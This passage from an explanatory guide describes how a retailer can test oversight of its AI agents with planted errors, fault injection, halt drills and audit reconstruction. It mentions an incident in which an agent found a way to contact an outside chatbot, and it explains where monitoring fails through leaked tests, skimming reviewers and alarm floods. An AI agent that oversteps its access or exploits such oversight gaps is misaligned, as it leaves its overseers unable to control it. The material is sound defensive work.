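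The registry could become a new single point of failure. Suppose agents must renew their credentials there every hour. If a company withdraws an agent's permission, the agent can take at most 40 more actions at the retailer's usual pace. But if the registry is down for longer than an hour, every agent that depends on it stops. Credentials that last 24 hours would let companies survive most outages, but a faulty agent could then take up to 960 more actions. A sensible compromise would be to use short-lived credentials for payments and large orders and longer-lived ones for routine work, and to have several organisations issue them.

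The incident service and the list of emergency contacts avoid most of these problems. They need little confidential data and cost little to run, and agents can keep working if the service or the list goes offline. Companies could set these up first and add a shared log later for the trades where the losses justify it. The retailer, with one supplier and one carrier, doesn't need to wait for any of these, because a contract with the supplier can give it nearly everything a shared scheme would.

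## Testing whether the oversight works

The retailer now has reviewers, checkpoints, a halt command, an audit trail and a contract with its supplier, but it doesn't know whether they would stop a wrong order. A quarter without incidents is weak evidence that they would, because an error can go unnoticed for months. The retailer will learn more by introducing errors on purpose and recording who notices them, how long that takes and what happens next.

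### Planting errors in the review queue

A planted error is a known mistake that a company puts into the review stream to see whether reviewers catch it. AI developers already test their automatic monitors this way. But *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports finding no comparable published test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

The easiest way to make a planted error is to copy a genuine order and change one thing. The retailer's list of errors that got past a checkpoint is the best guide to what to change. Each planted error also has to reach the reviewer the way a real one would. A forecast of 105,000 units would come with a notice that it far exceeds last year's sales, while a forecast of 12,500 would appear only in the random sample.

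A few precautions keep planted errors from doing damage:

- Software blocks the planted order whatever the reviewer decides. The retailer should try this out with a harmless order first.
- The order exists only in the review queue, so no agent can read it, remember it or learn from it.
- The reviewer finds out that the case was planted right after deciding, before calling the supplier or halting anything.
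- Somebody outside the review team keeps the list. Reviewers know that planting happens, but not when.

The retailer also has to count refusals of correct orders, because a reviewer who refused every order would catch every planted error. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test of automated checks on scientific code that used 65 planted defects and 69 defect-free changes. The checks stopped 64 of the defects. One reviewing agent rejected 46 cases, 44 of them because of the planted defect. The retailer should likewise count a catch only if the reviewer names the right problem.

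### How the method has worked at airports

Airports have used planted errors for years. Their X-ray machines occasionally add a stored image of a gun or bomb to the picture of a real bag, and the screener gets immediate feedback. In the European Union and the United States, screeners who catch too few of these images have to retrain.

Airport baggage screeners usually score high on tests that use planted threat images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted images. But 51 screeners who rated a sample of the images judged 34% of them unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse. Such images are probably easier to spot than a real threat, so screeners likely catch less than 88% of real threats. The scores are more useful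 for comparing screeners, since those who do well on planted images also do better on a certification test.

Tests can also leak to the people being tested. *Aviation Security* (2016), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, describes tests in which people tried to carry banned items through airport checkpoints. Screeners at 40 airports did worse after a contractor took over the tests from local staff. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and some airports had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise.

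In a separate 2015 investigation, US government testers got banned items past screeners in more than 95% of attempts, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Johnson Touts Improvements at TSA, But Problems Persist*. They were testing the whole checkpoint, including its equipment and procedures, and in another country, so the result doesn't contradict the 88%. But it gives the retailer good reason to test more than just its reviewers.

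The planting of test images can also stop without anyone noticing. GAO found that nearly 14% of US airports reported no planted-image results in fiscal year 2013. The agency in charge blamed software problems that had left image planting switched off on some new machines. It had no process for checking that every airport had reported.

Planted errors may improve attention as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters on a screen. In one experiment, adding planted letters with feedback raised the share of other targets they found from 68% to 76%. In another, students looked for two different letters but the researchers planted only one, and the students got no better at finding the other.

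### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose reviewers miss 5% of a certain kind of error. Their chance of catching *n* planted errors in a row is 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 errors and 4.8% for 59. So if reviewers catch 59 out of 59, the retailer can conclude with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5% of such errors.

Any misses raise the number required:

| Planted errors missed | Needed to show a miss rate below 5% | Below 10% | Below 20% |
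|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 29 | 14 |
| 1 | 93 | 46 | 22 |
| 2 | 124 | 61 | 30 |

Suppose the retailer plants 60 errors and its reviewers miss six. The observed miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could be higher. If it were 18.8%, reviewers would miss six or fewer only 5% of the time, so the retailer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 19%.

Detection rates from small tests are very imprecise. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an AI auditor found 10 of 12 planted defects, or 83%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 55% to 95%.

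The calculation assumes that each planted error is a separate trial. Sixty copies of the same misread chart would be closer to one trial, because a reviewer who recognised the first would look out for the rest.

### Why the result covers only the kinds planted

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) had 20 professionals review a data analysis with eight planted defects. Five of the defects were visible in the text, such as a measure of a tool's adoption that left out everyone who hadn't adopted it. Participants caught these 28% of the time. Finding the other three required checking a claim against the evidence, and participants caught those 5% of the time. Two of the three went unnoticed by all 20 participants. The same reviewers could therefore look mediocre or nearly useless, depending on which defects the test included.

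People who plant errors to test reviewers can easily forget to include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. Together the systems caught 93, and all seven they missed were omissions. If the retailer plants only wrong quantities, it won't learn whether reviewers notice a missing delivery condition.

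To test whether its auditors notice patterns that appear only across many orders, the retailer can make every forecast slightly too high in a copy of a month's records.

### Normal load and ample time

A low catch rate may mean that reviewers are short of time or that they lack the information to see the problem. To find out which, the retailer can give them a second set of errors, of the same kinds and difficulty, with no time limit.

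Suppose reviewers catch 42 of 60 errors (70%) in their normal queue and 19 of 20 (95%) with ample time. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, so the retailer should reduce the queue or add a reviewer. If they instead caught 14 of 20 (70%) with ample time, adding reviewers would waste money. The reviewers would need training or better evidence, such as the original sales chart.

People will probably be more alert in a special session than during normal work. That is acceptable here because the second figure is meant to show the best they can do with the information they have.

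### Injecting faults at handoffs, memory and tools

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault at a chosen point in a system and following its effects. The retailer should start by testing in a copy of its system with a simulated supplier, bank and carrier, running each task with and without the fault. Reid and colleagues recommended in 2025 that companies test in stages that gradually increase the exposure to real harm.

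| Where | Example of a fault | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff | The order arrives without its delivery date | Whether the receiving agent stops, asks or guesses |
| Memory | The planning agent's notes contain an old sales figure | How many agents adopt it, and whether it returns the day after somebody corrects it |
| Tool | The sales database returns last month's data as current | Whether anyone notices, and how many actions later |

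Faults that leave a message readable deserve the most attention. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected faults into 15,882 runs of small multi-agent systems. Among failed runs with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble. That share was 76.2% when part of a message's content was missing, and zero when the final handoff of evidence never arrived.

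*AgentCheck* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tests of twelve kinds of tool fault on five agent setups. By its scores, agents handled about 92% of the cases in which a tool failed outright, but only 48% of those in which it returned bad data. A retailer that tests its agents only by switching off the database will therefore overestimate how well they handle tool faults.

Counting completed tasks is also misleading. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), tool faults cut the average quality score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, yet the larger of two models still completed 91% of its tasks. It withstood the faults no better than the smaller model.

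Software for these tests is still incomplete. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can disturb messages, model calls and tool calls, but not yet memory, so the retailer may have to edit a copy of an agent's memory by hand.

### Timing a halt

A halt drill measures how long the company takes to stop its agents. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into three parts and cite an incident at OpenAI in which an agent found a way to contact an outside chatbot. The last column shows how much the retailer's own agents would do in the same time, at 200 actions an hour:

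| Delay | OpenAI's incident | Actions at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| From the agent's action to the alarm | Up to 15 minutes | 50 |
| From the alarm to a person's review | 3 minutes | 10 |
| From the start of the review to the stop | 2.5 hours | 500 |

Most of the delay came after a person had started looking, so a faster alarm would have made little difference. A company that timed only how quickly staff respond to alarms would miss this delay.

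The retailer should run the drill on the live system at a quiet hour, because stopping a copy of the system doesn't prove that the real passwords stop working. The drill starts with a false alarm that the person on duty believes is real. An observer records when that person gives the halt command, when the last agent stops, and how many actions the agents take in between. The observer also checks that sub-agents have stopped and that the records are safe. Finally, the observer measures how long the supplier and carrier take to confirm a pause on one test job.

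Some drills should include a flood of alarms. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review about 50 a week. At that pace, the backlog would take almost two years to clear.

### Reconstructing a finished job

In a reconstruction test, reviewers who had no part in a finished job explain it from its record alone. They have to identify who authorised each step, where each important number came from and, if something went wrong, which entry contains the first mistake. Some of the jobs should come from the fault injection tests, so that the retailer knows the right answer. Others should contain no mistake, because reviewers who expect one may report one that isn't there.

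The retailer should measure how many answers are right, how long they take and which questions can't be answered from the record. The last measure may be the most useful. Even in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, which was designed to trace faults, only 69% of the runs with an injected fault had complete records of whether anything detected it.

### Routine measures and what they conceal

Between tests, the retailer can track a few figures automatically:

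| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the queue | Reviewers are falling behind | They keep up by approving cases unread, or one urgent case is stuck behind a good average |
| Time per review | Reviewers have started to skim | A case is open on the screen while the reviewer does something else |
| Approvals per hour | The workload is rising | Most of the cases are trivial, or nobody is reading them |
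| Override rate (the share of cases a reviewer refuses or changes) | Agents and reviewers disagree | Reviewers have stopped looking, or refuse good orders |

The retailer should leave planted errors out of all four figures and separately count cases that software closed without a person. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) also suggests recording whether people found each defect during review, after review, or once the work was in use. A growing share of late discoveries is a bad sign, though this record can't include errors nobody has found.

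A falling override rate may mean better agents or less attentive reviewers, and planted errors can tell the two apart. If reviewers rarely refuse a good order, the override rate is roughly the share of bad cases multiplied by the share of those that reviewers catch. Planted errors provide an estimate of the catch rate, so the retailer can work out the share of bad cases:

| | Override rate | Planted errors caught | Estimated share of bad cases |
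|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter | 3% | 39% | 7.7% |
| This quarter, if the agents improved | 1% | 39% | 2.6% |
| This quarter, if reviewers stopped paying attention | 1% | 13% | 7.7% |

With 60 planted errors a quarter, the drop from 39% to 13% would mean about 8 catches instead of 23, far too large a change to be chance. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, as they are at airports, the true share of bad cases is higher than the table's estimate.

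### A quarterly test for the retailer

One planted error each working day comes to about 60 a quarter, which the reviewer can handle in the time left free for difficult cases. The retailer could combine them with the other tests as follows:

| Test | Pass mark | Change if the retailer fails |
|---|---|---|
| 60 planted errors in the normal queue: 20 wrong quantities, 20 wrong products or repeated orders, 20 missing or outdated sources | At most 6 misses, and at most 3 of any kind | Reduce the queue or add a reviewer, provided reviewers pass the next test |
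| 20 wrong and 20 correct orders, spread over two days | At least 18 wrong orders caught and at most 2 correct ones refused | Show reviewers the original source, or train them |
| Nine injected faults, three each at handoffs, memory and tools | No wrong order or payment gets out | Add a check before the first agent that accepted the fault |
| One unannounced halt drill | Halt command within 10 minutes of the alarm, the retailer's agents stopped a minute later, partners' confirmation within 5 minutes of a request | Let the person on duty halt without asking, repair the halt software, or replace a partner's emergency contact |
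| Three finished jobs to reconstruct | The first mistake, or its absence, correctly identified within 30 minutes per job | Add the missing field to the audit trail |

The pass marks reflect the retailer's judgement of how much risk to accept. It shouldn't relax them because its reviewers are confident, since Dissanayake and colleagues found that people were often highly confident while missing silent defects. Even good reviewers will sometimes fail the first test. A team with a true miss rate of 5% for each kind of planted defect would stay within both limits 94% of the time, compared with 54% for a team with a true miss rate of 10%. A narrow failure is therefore a reason to examine the missed cases, not to discipline anyone.

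The limits for each kind of error are weaker evidence. Three misses out of 20 show only that the true miss rate is probably below 34%. The nine injected faults are also too few to establish a reliable failure rate, but even one wrong payment that gets out shows where a check is missing.

After each change, the retailer should repeat the failed test with new errors, because reviewers will remember the old ones. It should also retest whenever it replaces a model or connects another agent, without waiting for the end of the quarter.
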